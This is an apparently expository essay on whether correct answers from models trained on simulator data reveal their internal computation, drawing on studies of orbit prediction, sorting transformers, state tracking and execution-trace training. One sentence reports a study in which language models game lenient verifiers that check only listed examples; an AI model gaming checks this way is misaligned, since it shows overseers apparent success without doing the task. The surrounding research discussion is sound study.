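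They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force depends on neither the distance nor the star's mass.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so it cannot be worked out from the planet's path. To keep this from making the test unfair, the researchers included two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within each system, only the distance then varied. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases. They recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

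### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. If a model has learned to organise orbits by their physical state, it should use that state when it learns a new quantity from a few examples. The test works as follows:

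1. Create 100 small datasets with 100 examples each. Each example pairs part of an orbit with a number calculated from its true state. The formula for the number is a weighted sum that differs from one dataset to the next.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how much the predictions differ, averaged over the copies.
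5. Repeat the process with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

With $m_k(x)$ as the prediction of copy $k$ for orbit $x$, the average difference in step 4 is

$$d(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{k=1}^{100} \bigl(m_k(x_i) - m_k(x_j)\bigr)^2.$$

Each copy, whatever quantity it has learned, should make nearly the same predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state. But the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

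A simpler experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a transformer on the moves of a walker who can step left, step right or stay on a line of five positions. The move the model rated most likely was always legal. But after fine-tuning, it scored only 0.48 for treating different routes to the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

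All three moves are legal from each of the three middle positions, so a model can predict legal moves without tracking which of these positions the walker is in. The transformer was worse at telling apart positions with the same legal moves (0.63) than positions with different legal moves (0.71). Similarly, a model trained only on the shop's final stock can get a perfect score without tracking which entries the count leaves out.

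### Replies from 2026

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbital experiment and argued that the fine-tuning had destroyed what the model had learned about physics. They left the network unchanged and trained a probe, a small model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activations. The inductive bias probe, despite its similar name, uses only a model's outputs.

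Across 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with only 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's predictions. A similar probe that read the positions directly, without the network, reached 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to read. In the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance.

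This is a serious objection to the conclusion that the original model had no useful information about force. But good orbit predictions still don't imply good answers about force, because the fine-tuned model's answers about force were still bad. The probe also had to learn from correct force values, and its success does not show that the network uses force to predict positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the design of the original model. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. They used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network received.

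| Past positions visible | Force | Size and shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The figures show how well a linear probe could read each quantity, with 1 as a perfect score. The network with two positions encoded the force precisely, as a Newtonian calculation would require. The network with 100 positions encoded the ellipse that the planet follows, as in Kepler's description of orbits, and made more accurate long-range predictions. Someone choosing between the two by their agreement with the simulator would therefore pick the one that encodes force less precisely.

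A similar gap appears in agents that control simulated machines. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions on simple objects such as a pendulum. Some agents performed their tasks well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one type of agent, the researchers removed the other learned parts and planned actions using the predictions alone. Agents with accurate predictions did as well as before, but agents that had learned from images to control a pendulum or balance a pole on a cart did much worse.

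Training a model to answer one question can still help it answer others. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained it to identify which player had more pieces. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier training. EvolveScaler's training also improved results on all eight outside benchmarks. But finding out how much training helps with another question requires testing the model on that question.

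### Why unlimited tests are not enough

A simulator can produce as many test questions as anyone wants, so a team can test a model thoroughly within the generator's range. A billion correct answers with no errors would put the error rate in that range below about three in a billion. In a small enough world, the team can test every possible question. With five balls and two swaps, there are 120 starting arrangements and 10 possible pairs for each swap, which gives only $120 \times 10^2 = 12{,}000$ questions. With ten swaps, the total rises to 1.2 trillion.

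Adding more questions does not help if the scoring is too lenient. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) that a checker testing only the listed examples can reward an answer that states no general rule.

Testing a model on more questions from the same generator doesn't show how it handles inputs outside the generator's range. The network with seven fixed layers could answer a billion questions about 2 to 10 swaps correctly and still get every question about 20 to 40 swaps wrong. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, a generator can be extended: people can widen its range, add new kinds of event or write programs that answer new questions. But each extension has its own limits. The best recurrent network of Jung and colleagues scored 99.4% on 11 to 19 swaps, so a team that stopped there might have thought the problem was nearly solved. It scored only 35.1%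 on 20 to 40 swaps and almost zero on 40 to 80.

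## Why correct outputs do not reveal the internal computation

Suppose a model has answered every question the shop's generator can produce, and every answer was right. Nothing about its answers within that range is left to find out. How it arrives at them is still open, and the answers cannot settle it. The argument has three premises:

1. Training on final answers scores only the model's outputs.
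2. Different internal computations can give the same outputs.
3. If two computations give the same answer to every question asked, those answers are equally likely under both, so they do not favour either.

Correct answers alone therefore cannot show that there is an internal match, in which the model's internal states and steps correspond to the simulator's, and changing one in the model has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the simulator. The model may well work as the simulator does, and examining its internals may reveal whether it does.

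The training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the label. If the label is "11", two networks that give it the same probability have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ. Most training recipes also influence the internals to some extent. Weight decay, for example, shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step, which favours some internal arrangements over others. But it does not use the simulator's state, so it has no particular tendency to make the network's internals match that state.

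### Three readers of one log

Imagine three readers who each receive the shop's five-event log and the question about the final stock.

| Reader | Method | What the reader holds after E3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Updates the stock after every event | The number 15 | 11 |
| Collector | Waits for the question, discards E1, E3 and E4, then computes 10 + 5 − 4 | Three unprocessed records | 11 |
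| Lookup table | Finds the row that contains this exact log | The first part of a row | 11 |

Only the running-total method works the way the simulator does. Changing its total from 15 to 25 after E3 would make it end at 21. The same change can't be made to the collector because it doesn't keep a running total.

The lookup table is practical only for short logs. If each event is one of 20 possibilities, there are $20^5$ = 3.2 million logs of five events, and a laptop could store them all with their answers. For logs of 100 events, the table would need about $10^{130}$ rows.

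Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a well-known machine of this kind, which holds typed conversations. Its programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

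Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. The argument about simulators does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that a table and a calculation could give the same answers.

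One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. That reply is fair in an argument about what a word means, but less satisfying to someone assessing a real network. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each stores 128 billion bits, far too few for $10^{130}$ rows, so if it reliably gets random 100-event logs right, it is not using a complete table.

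This inference is sound, but it uses the size of the network as well as its answers. Block similarly argues that people who try to save the behavioural definition by requiring an intelligent system to avoid an explosion of stored cases have added a condition on what happens inside the system. Size also doesn't distinguish the running total from the collector, since both methods fit in a few lines of code.

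### Why more answers do not help

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change the odds between two mechanisms, $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid \text{answers})}{P(M_2 \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid M_1)}{P(\text{answers} \mid M_2)}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is 1 after any number of questions, because the running total and the collector both give the right answer with certainty. Someone who starts out thinking the running total is four times as likely as the collector should therefore end with the same odds. *SIFT* (2026) proves the equivalent result for automatic detectors, which must give identical scores to two mechanisms with identical responses.

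Correct answers are evidence against a mechanism that would get some of the questions wrong. Suppose the model that adds the shop's last delivery and subtracts the last sale is right on 60% of logs. Its chance of ten correct answers in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, so ten correct answers reduce its odds by a factor of about 165 relative to a model that keeps a running total, which is always right. Testing is therefore a good way to eliminate inaccurate methods, but it cannot distinguish between methods that pass every test.

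### Two ways to sort a list

The three readers are imaginary, but *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) describes a case where real training does not always lead to the same computation.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to sort. Each input was a list of 16 different whole numbers between 1 and 256 in random order, and the network had to write them out from smallest to largest, one at a time. The networks had two attention layers, the parts that let a transformer draw on information from other positions in its sequence, although one is enough for this task. Every network trained on the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

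Gatmiry and colleagues compared networks that all sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly. They then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. Removing the first attention layer broke every network. The researchers call the networks that do not need the second layer single-stage, and the others two-stage.

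After writing a number, the network has to find the next larger one. In a one-layer network, attention spreads over about 3.6 candidates on average, and later parts of the network apparently select the right one. In a two-layer network, both layers concentrate on about 1.5 candidates. The first layer mostly handles cases where the next number is close, and the second takes over as the gap grows. For medium gaps, the experiments suggest that the first layer supplies a rough upper limit and the second searches below it.

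This difference affects how the networks sort other lists. Two-stage networks trained only on lists of 16 numbers could sort lists of any length up to the maximum of 256 almost perfectly. Single-stage networks failed on long lists and on lists of 16 consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 41 to 56 in shuffled order.

An ordinary test would never have found this. There are 241 runs of 16 consecutive integers between 1 and 256, so the chance that a random list is one of them is

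$$\frac{241}{\binom{256}{16}} \approx \frac{241}{1.0 \times 10^{25}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-23}.$$

Training used about 246 million lists, in 60,000 batches of 4,096. The expected number of consecutive runs among them is $6 \times 10^{-15}$. A tester who drew a billion random lists per second would wait about 1.3 million years, on average, for the first consecutive run.

A random list of 16 numbers contains on average 0.94 pairs of neighbours, such as 41 and 42, so the networks' training data included many such pairs. But it lacked crowded lists. Longer lists are more crowded, because the average gap between $K$ distinct sorted numbers drawn from 1 to $N$ is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With $N = 256$, the gap is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. A list of 256 contains every number, so every gap is 1.

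The team could also control which kind of network emerged by changing the size of the starting weights. In a version with numbers up to 128, they trained 100 networks in each condition. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 0.01, 26% of the networks became two-stage. When the second layer's starting size was raised to 0.013, all of them did, and when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead, none did.

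Based on these figures, a network from the equal-weights condition has a 26% chance of being two-stage. By Bayes' rule, seeing it sort a million random lists of 16 items correctly should leave that probability at 26%. Learning how large its starting weights were could change the probability to 0% or 100%, even without seeing any of its outputs.

The sorting networks are a slightly weaker example than the three readers because the two kinds disagree on some possible lists. This makes little practical difference to a test drawn from the training generator, which will never produce a consecutive run.

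### Addition on a circle and shuffled objects

An older example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 7 is 3. Networks trained on it typically represent each number as an angle on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that some networks add the two angles, while others average the two points and use the direction of the midpoint. For 2 + 4 on a twelve-hour clock, the angles are 60° and 120°. Adding them gives 180°, which is 6 o'clock. The midpoint lies at 90°, and doubling this also gives 180°.

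*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the scores that the two methods give to a candidate answer $c$ for $a + b$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here $k$ sets the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the midpoint method, "Pizza", does not depend on $c$. It therefore makes the network less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle, but both scores are highest for the same answer. (The factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, and networks get around this by using several values of $k$ at once.)

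This became a standard example of different methods producing the same outputs, but it may be mistaken. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and found that both designs had almost the same internal structure, which had previously been associated with the midpoint method. They conclude that both use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that a single, more abstract method underlies both.

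Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task closer to the shop example. They trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles and found signs of two methods. In one, the network combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, which covers 100 shuffles in about seven rounds. In the shop, this would mean merging "sold 3" and "received 5" into "up 2" without knowing the opening stock. In the other method, the network first determines whether the shuffles amount to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then finds the right one among the rest.

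Two runs that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods. Networks that combined shuffles directly generally did better on longer sequences. The team found no evidence that either group simulated the shuffles step by step, which is how replay works. They caution that a network using either method must show the signs they looked for, but that these signs do not prove it uses that method.

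Large language models trained on ordinary text also seem not to keep a running state. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, then instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them, and finally asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the text predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box. Probes for the location of every mentioned object, whichever box the question named, were less than 30% accurate.

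Simple probes can miss information that a network stores in a complicated form, so the low figure does not rule out a running state. But further tests also suggested that the model gathers the relevant records once it reaches the question, much like the collector.

### Does training favour one computation?

Correct answers would be better evidence that a network's internal computation matches the simulator's if nearly all networks that gave them worked in the same way. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) offers some support for this. Schiffman trained three small transformers on sequences from a four-state Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. The chain is a very small simulator with randomness.

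When Schiffman compared the three networks' weights directly, he found almost nothing in common. Each network had an internal state of 64 numbers, but keeping only a three-dimensional part of it, which he calls the algorithmic core, preserved the network's accuracy. Removing the core reduced accuracy to chance. After a change of coordinates, the cores of different networks matched, with correlations near 0.99. Each core's step-to-step changes also had nearly the same eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how a process evolves) as the chain's transition table.

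A network trained only on a simulator's output can develop an internal process that closely resembles the simulator. Schiffman also found shared structure in larger models. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a single internal direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and reversing that direction switched the verb from one form to the other.

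This evidence raises the prior probability of an internal match, but Schiffman obtained it by looking inside the networks. He examined three networks for the Markov chain, and when he trained three others on modular addition, they used different sets of rotations. The sorting networks show that convergence can fail even when the data and design are identical. A team that wanted to rely on convergence would need to know how often networks of its own design converge on its own task, which it could learn only by inspecting a sample of them. Even if 99 out of 100 networks matched, a perfect test score would not show whether a given network was one of the 99.

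Apparent differences between computations may also come from the methods researchers use to find them. A circuit is a small set of connections that can reproduce most of a network's performance on a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one simple task, copying the word that followed the same words earlier in the text. Circuits extracted with rare words looked different from those extracted with common ones, but even repeated extractions with similar words gave different circuits.

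But the differences did not seem to matter. Connections found with one group of words usually worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the team built networks that used two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss small effects or differences within a single component.

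Two different wiring diagrams are therefore poor evidence of two different computations. This is a good reason to doubt some claims about multiple methods, but it does not account for the sorting results, where the two kinds of network reacted in opposite ways to the same removal and failed on different lists. The 75 circuits also came from repeated extractions on each of five trained models, so they provide little evidence about whether separate training runs converge.

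### What new kinds of input can show

A more practical objection is that a tester can use questions that don't come from the training generator. If a model also succeeds on much longer histories or unfamiliar events, that seems to be evidence that it has learned the real rules.

It is, whenever the competing mechanisms predict different results. Take a sorting network from the condition with equal starting weights, with its 26% chance of being two-stage. Suppose that a two-stage network always sorts a run of consecutive integers and that a single-stage network has a 1% chance of doing so. One success then raises the probability of a two-stage network to

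$$\frac{0.26}{0.26 + 0.74 \times 0.01} \approx 97\%.$$

A single well-chosen list can thus tell the two candidates apart when a million random lists could not. But the calculation includes only those two candidates, and the researchers knew which list to choose because they had already studied both kinds of network.

Other results from Gatmiry and colleagues show how such an inference can go wrong. They trained some networks with two attention heads (units that work side by side) per layer instead of one. One group of these was entirely single-stage, yet every network in it could sort longer lists. Someone who had concluded from the original networks that only two-stage networks can do this would have misclassified the whole group. The researchers also trained networks with four attention layers. Those that needed two, three or all four layers could all sort longer lists, so success did not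 reveal how many layers a network used.

The connection between a network's method and its success can even reverse. In finding the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks did better on longer lists than two-stage ones. Two-stage networks performed worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Good performance on longer inputs therefore doesn't show how a network works, unless someone has already studied similar networks on the same task.

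The shop has the same problem. The running total and the collector agree as long as no sale exceeds the stock. If a customer tries to buy 20 units when only 12 are left, the running total method rejects the sale, while the simple collector subtracts 20 anyway. A model that handles this case correctly is not a simple collector, but it could be a collector that checks each sale against the earlier records before including it. That collector would give the same answers as the running total on every further test of this kind.

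Failures can be more informative than successes, because one reproducible counterexample shows that a model does not fully match the simulator, while no number of correct outputs can show that it does. For example, if a model is claimed to use the shop's rules but ignores any retraction that comes more than 50 events after the sale, it does not match the simulator on those histories.

### When the outputs are all that matters

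For many uses, someone who only needs stock counts can reasonably ignore which method produces them. If the logs in use come from the same distribution as the test logs, the measured error rate applies whether the model keeps a running total or collects records. Using a different method from the simulator's is also not a defect in itself. Block imagines Martians who behave just like people but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Similarly, combining shuffles in pairs may suit a transformer better than replaying them one at a time.

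The method a model uses starts to matter when conditions change. If the shop begins to use longer logs, two models with the same test score may perform very differently, as the sorting networks did. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), transformers that learned to track state without writing out the steps often failed outside their training range, even though they succeeded within it.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules. The networks used the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons. With a standard learning rule, the first hidden layer had an effective size of about 154 neurons out of 256. A rule that equalised the strength of the learning signal across neurons raised this to 254. Test accuracy was 99.8% with the standard rule and 97.6% with the equalising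 rule, so the answers gave little sign of how differently the networks distributed the computation.

Further changes to the networks revealed the difference. The networks that spread the work widely were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The networks with a smaller effective size could lose more neurons to pruning, which removes the least useful neurons to reduce the computation a network needs. These smaller networks also learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle. A team that plans to compress or retrain its model therefore has reason to examine the model's internals even if all its current answers are correct.

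Knowing how a model computes its answers can also help a team find errors. Tang and colleagues found that when an instruction removes an object from a box, the models mark the object's name as something not to say instead of updating the box's contents. Because the mark applies everywhere, not just to that box, the researchers predicted failures that existing tests had missed, then confirmed them by questioning the models. Cancelling the mark fixed some of these failures.

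Finally, some uses depend on the model's internal state. Suppose a company wants to catch mistakes early by reading the stock from the model's activations after each event. This could work if the model keeps a running total. But a collector has no stock figure until the question arrives, so the company would have nothing to read before then, even if the model's final answers were always correct.

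## Training on the simulator's intermediate steps

If a model can reach correct answers by the wrong method, an obvious response is to train it on the right one. A simulator makes this easy, because replaying the shop's event history gives the stock after every event. The states 7, 12, 15, 15 and 11 are therefore all computed labels, each as exact as the final answer.

Written out before the answer, these states form a trace. Supervised fine-tuning on the trace adds one term to the loss for each state $s_t$:

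$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \; - \; \log p_\theta(y \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_T)$$

For the shop, the loss now has six terms instead of one. The term for E3 penalizes a model that predicts a stock of 12 after the retraction, even if the model still reaches 11 at the end. But like the loss on final answers, each term scores only the model's output, so training on the steps doesn't specify how the network computes them.

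### Recording a trace and putting it into words

Much recent work uses ordinary code instead of a purpose-built world. A Python interpreter is a simulator because its state is the program's variables, and each line of code changes them by fixed rules. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, released in 2025, as the first language model with public weights to train on Python traces at large scale.

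Recording every variable after every line produces a complete trace, but a single loop can make it enormous. The pipeline in *CodeAlchemy* (2026) instead has a language model add code that prints each program's state at 15 to 25 points. The pipeline discards about 75% of the files because their traces are empty or inconsistent.

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, recorded line-by-line traces of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 solutions to programming-contest problems. A language model then rewrote the traces as explanations in plain English. The explanations resemble the reasoning that models already write, and one sentence can summarise a long loop. The team kept only explanations that ended with the correct output, which left about 80 million explanations for the functions.

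Adding these explanations to the fine-tuning data raised scores on CruxEval, which asks what a short Python function returns, from 48.5% to 75.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 37.5% to 68.0% for one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning on predicting outputs then narrowed the gap between models trained with and without the explanations. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on harder contest programs if its fine-tuning data had included the explanations and 75.7% if it had not. Models also solved 2 to 8 percentage points more problems when they simulated their own candidate solutions on example tests and submitted the one that seemed to pass the most.

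But the rewriting step weakens the guarantee. The interpreter's states are exact, but a model wrote the explanations, and the filter checked only the final output. One published explanation covers a function that runs through the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. It describes a running value as "incrementally adding 1", although the value stays at 1 throughout. The explanation passed the filter because it ends with the correct output.

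### Rewards for the steps

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, avoided this problem by turning the interpreter's record into questions with exact answers. Some ask which line runs next, and others ask for a variable's value and type after a certain line. For the shop, the equivalents would be "Does the program book E4 or ignore it?" and "What is the stock after E3?" Each training program comes with about eight such questions on average, and the reward combines them with the final output:

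$$R = 2\,\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{steps}}\bigr]$$

$R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of step questions answered correctly, and the team set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A model that gets the output right earns 1.75 out of 2 if it also gets six of eight steps right, and still earns 1 if it gets every step wrong.

The table shows three scores from REval, a benchmark with questions about a program's execution as well as its result. The models in all four rows start from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

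| Training | Final output | Variable states | Execution path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.3% | 51.7% | 49.7% |
| Reward without step questions | 77.3% | 65.1% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward without step questions | 82.3% | 67.2% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward with step questions | 83.2% | 74.5% | 73.0% |

Training without questions about intermediate steps raised the output score by up to 22 points but hardly changed the model's knowledge of the execution path. Rewarding the steps fixed this but added less than one point to the output score. The average across the study's seven measures rose from 60.8% to 80.8%. The step questions contributed 4.5 of those 20 points, nearly all from the two measures of intermediate steps. The model also became somewhat better at writing code, averaging 57.1% after a further stage of training, compared with 54.9% without the step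 rewards.

Models mostly learned the kind of step they were trained on. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only answers to the questions about variables, the path score fell back to 54.6%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *StepCodeReasoner*, that rewarding a model for each correct intermediate value effectively rules out reaching the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Their system inserts print statements into a program, and the model must predict each printed value after some reasoning. This reward helped their 7-billion-parameter model reach 82.9% on REval, compared with 72.3% for an earlier method that mainly rewarded final outputs.

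The reward depends on whether the printed values match the interpreter's, not on the reasoning between them. The model receives a separate reward for its final answer, whether or not the earlier values were right. The system also puts no print statements inside loops, so two mistakes in a loop can cancel out before the next check. Step rewards discourage flawed reasoning but are far from ruling it out.

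### Answer, derivation and description

These claims conflate three properties that can occur separately: the answer is correct, the trace is a valid derivation (each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps), and the trace describes what the network actually did.

Suppose a model writes the stock levels 7, 12, 12, 15, 11 for the shop's five events. The final answer is right, but the trace is invalid because it applies the retraction one event late. Another model might write the valid trace 7, 12, 15, 15, 11 but compute the final 11 directly from the log instead of from the earlier numbers, so the trace would not describe how the model got its answer.

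The simulator can check the answer and the derivation exactly by comparing the text with a replay of the simulation. It has no record of the network's activations, so it cannot check a description of how the network produced the answer. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) accordingly calls a visible trace "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism".

### Correct answers with invalid traces

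*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often one of the first two properties holds without the other. It used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that records which quantities depend on which.

In one iGSM problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The solution computes 21 manatees per marsh, 21 glands per manatee, and 18 + 21 = 39 organs per manatee, then multiplies the organs per manatee by 21 to get the marsh's total. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant to the question.

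A program checks that the model's trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the requested quantity. This example has 21 manatees and 21 glands, so a trace that adds the manatees instead of the glands to the ilea gets the right total but fails the check.

The team trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested one model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

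| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (the longest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column is a share of the correct answers. Within the training range, almost every correct answer had a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which were slightly beyond that range, 750 of 2,376 correct answers (nearly a third) had an invalid trace. Accuracy on these problems varied by about ten percentage points between training runs, but the share of invalid traces was stable, and doubling the length of training barely changed it.

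Of the 750 invalid traces, 352 could not be parsed and 14 used names incorrectly. None contained an arithmetic error. The other 384 looked fine on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these cases the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, and in 119 the wrong value was later multiplied by zero.

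Wrong steps often still lead to the right answer when there are only 23 possible values, so the 31.6% figure probably would not carry over to problems with ordinary arithmetic. In a shop with thousands of units, using the wrong delivery would nearly always change the final count. The wrong steps would still occur, but more of them would produce wrong answers.

### Shuffled traces and traces from other problems

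Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged traces. In one version, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem, followed by the correct answer to the original problem. In another, they scrambled all the words and numbers in the first 10% or more of a trace's sentences. None of the resulting models wrote a valid trace.

| Text before the answer in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
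|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Trace with 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Trace with 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Trace from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that wrote about a different problem each time still answered 82% of problems correctly. This average is high partly because nearly half the test problems in that column have four operations or fewer, and the model got almost all of these right. Its accuracy fell to 20% at 15 operations and to 16–17% beyond the training range, where a model that always answered zero would score about 15%. Models with no trace did slightly better than this model throughout. The irrelevant traces therefore did not improve accuracy, and the networks could evidently solve short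 problems without any useful written steps.

Scrambling 10% of the sentences did not measurably lower the score. But "no valid traces" overstates the damage, because the remaining sentences were intact and the scrambled ones still contained the right names and values. The version with 30% scrambled is more informative. It scored 75% at 15 operations, three times the score without a trace, so text that fails the checker can still provide much of the benefit of a derivation.

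A trace with no unnecessary steps may reflect the training data rather than planning. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, found that their models computed only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. But their training traces also contained only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed everything, only 40% of its traces on problems with 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% when the training traces had only the needed quantities.

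Another test kept the text of some problems but changed the question to an earlier quantity. The model trained on tidy traces sometimes continued towards the answer to the original question. Among correctly answered problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. This share is still small, so the model usually adapted to the new question.

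The team notes that an invalid trace does not rule out useful computation inside the network, and that the experiments did not measure whether any trace, valid or invalid, described that computation. The models were also small and trained only on synthetic problems.

### Mazes and A* search

An earlier experiment used traces from a search algorithm. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, which always explores next the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

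$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the number still to go. Whenever A* adds a cell to its list of candidates or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and both numbers. A checker can replay these lines and find any move that A* could not have made, such as exploring a wall.

On mazes of the type used in training, a model trained without traces solved 10.0%, and one trained with correct traces solved 79.9%. When the second model solved a maze, its trace was also valid 97.7% of the time. A model trained with traces from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%, but none of its traces were valid. On a second type of maze, with randomly placed walls, the model trained with unrelated traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained with correct traces.

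In the word problems, however, training on irrelevant traces worked no better than training without traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder word problems require more steps in sequence, whereas the unfamiliar mazes only changed the layout within a grid of the same size. They also cite experiments in which meaningless filler text improved results on some tasks, perhaps because it lets a network do more computation before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues found that mixing a few irrelevant traces into the correct ones lowered accuracy, but replacing most or all of the correct ones raised it again. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones, at least for these mazes.

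As in the word problems, validity was lower outside the training range. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct solutions in that range, but for 51.8% when A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

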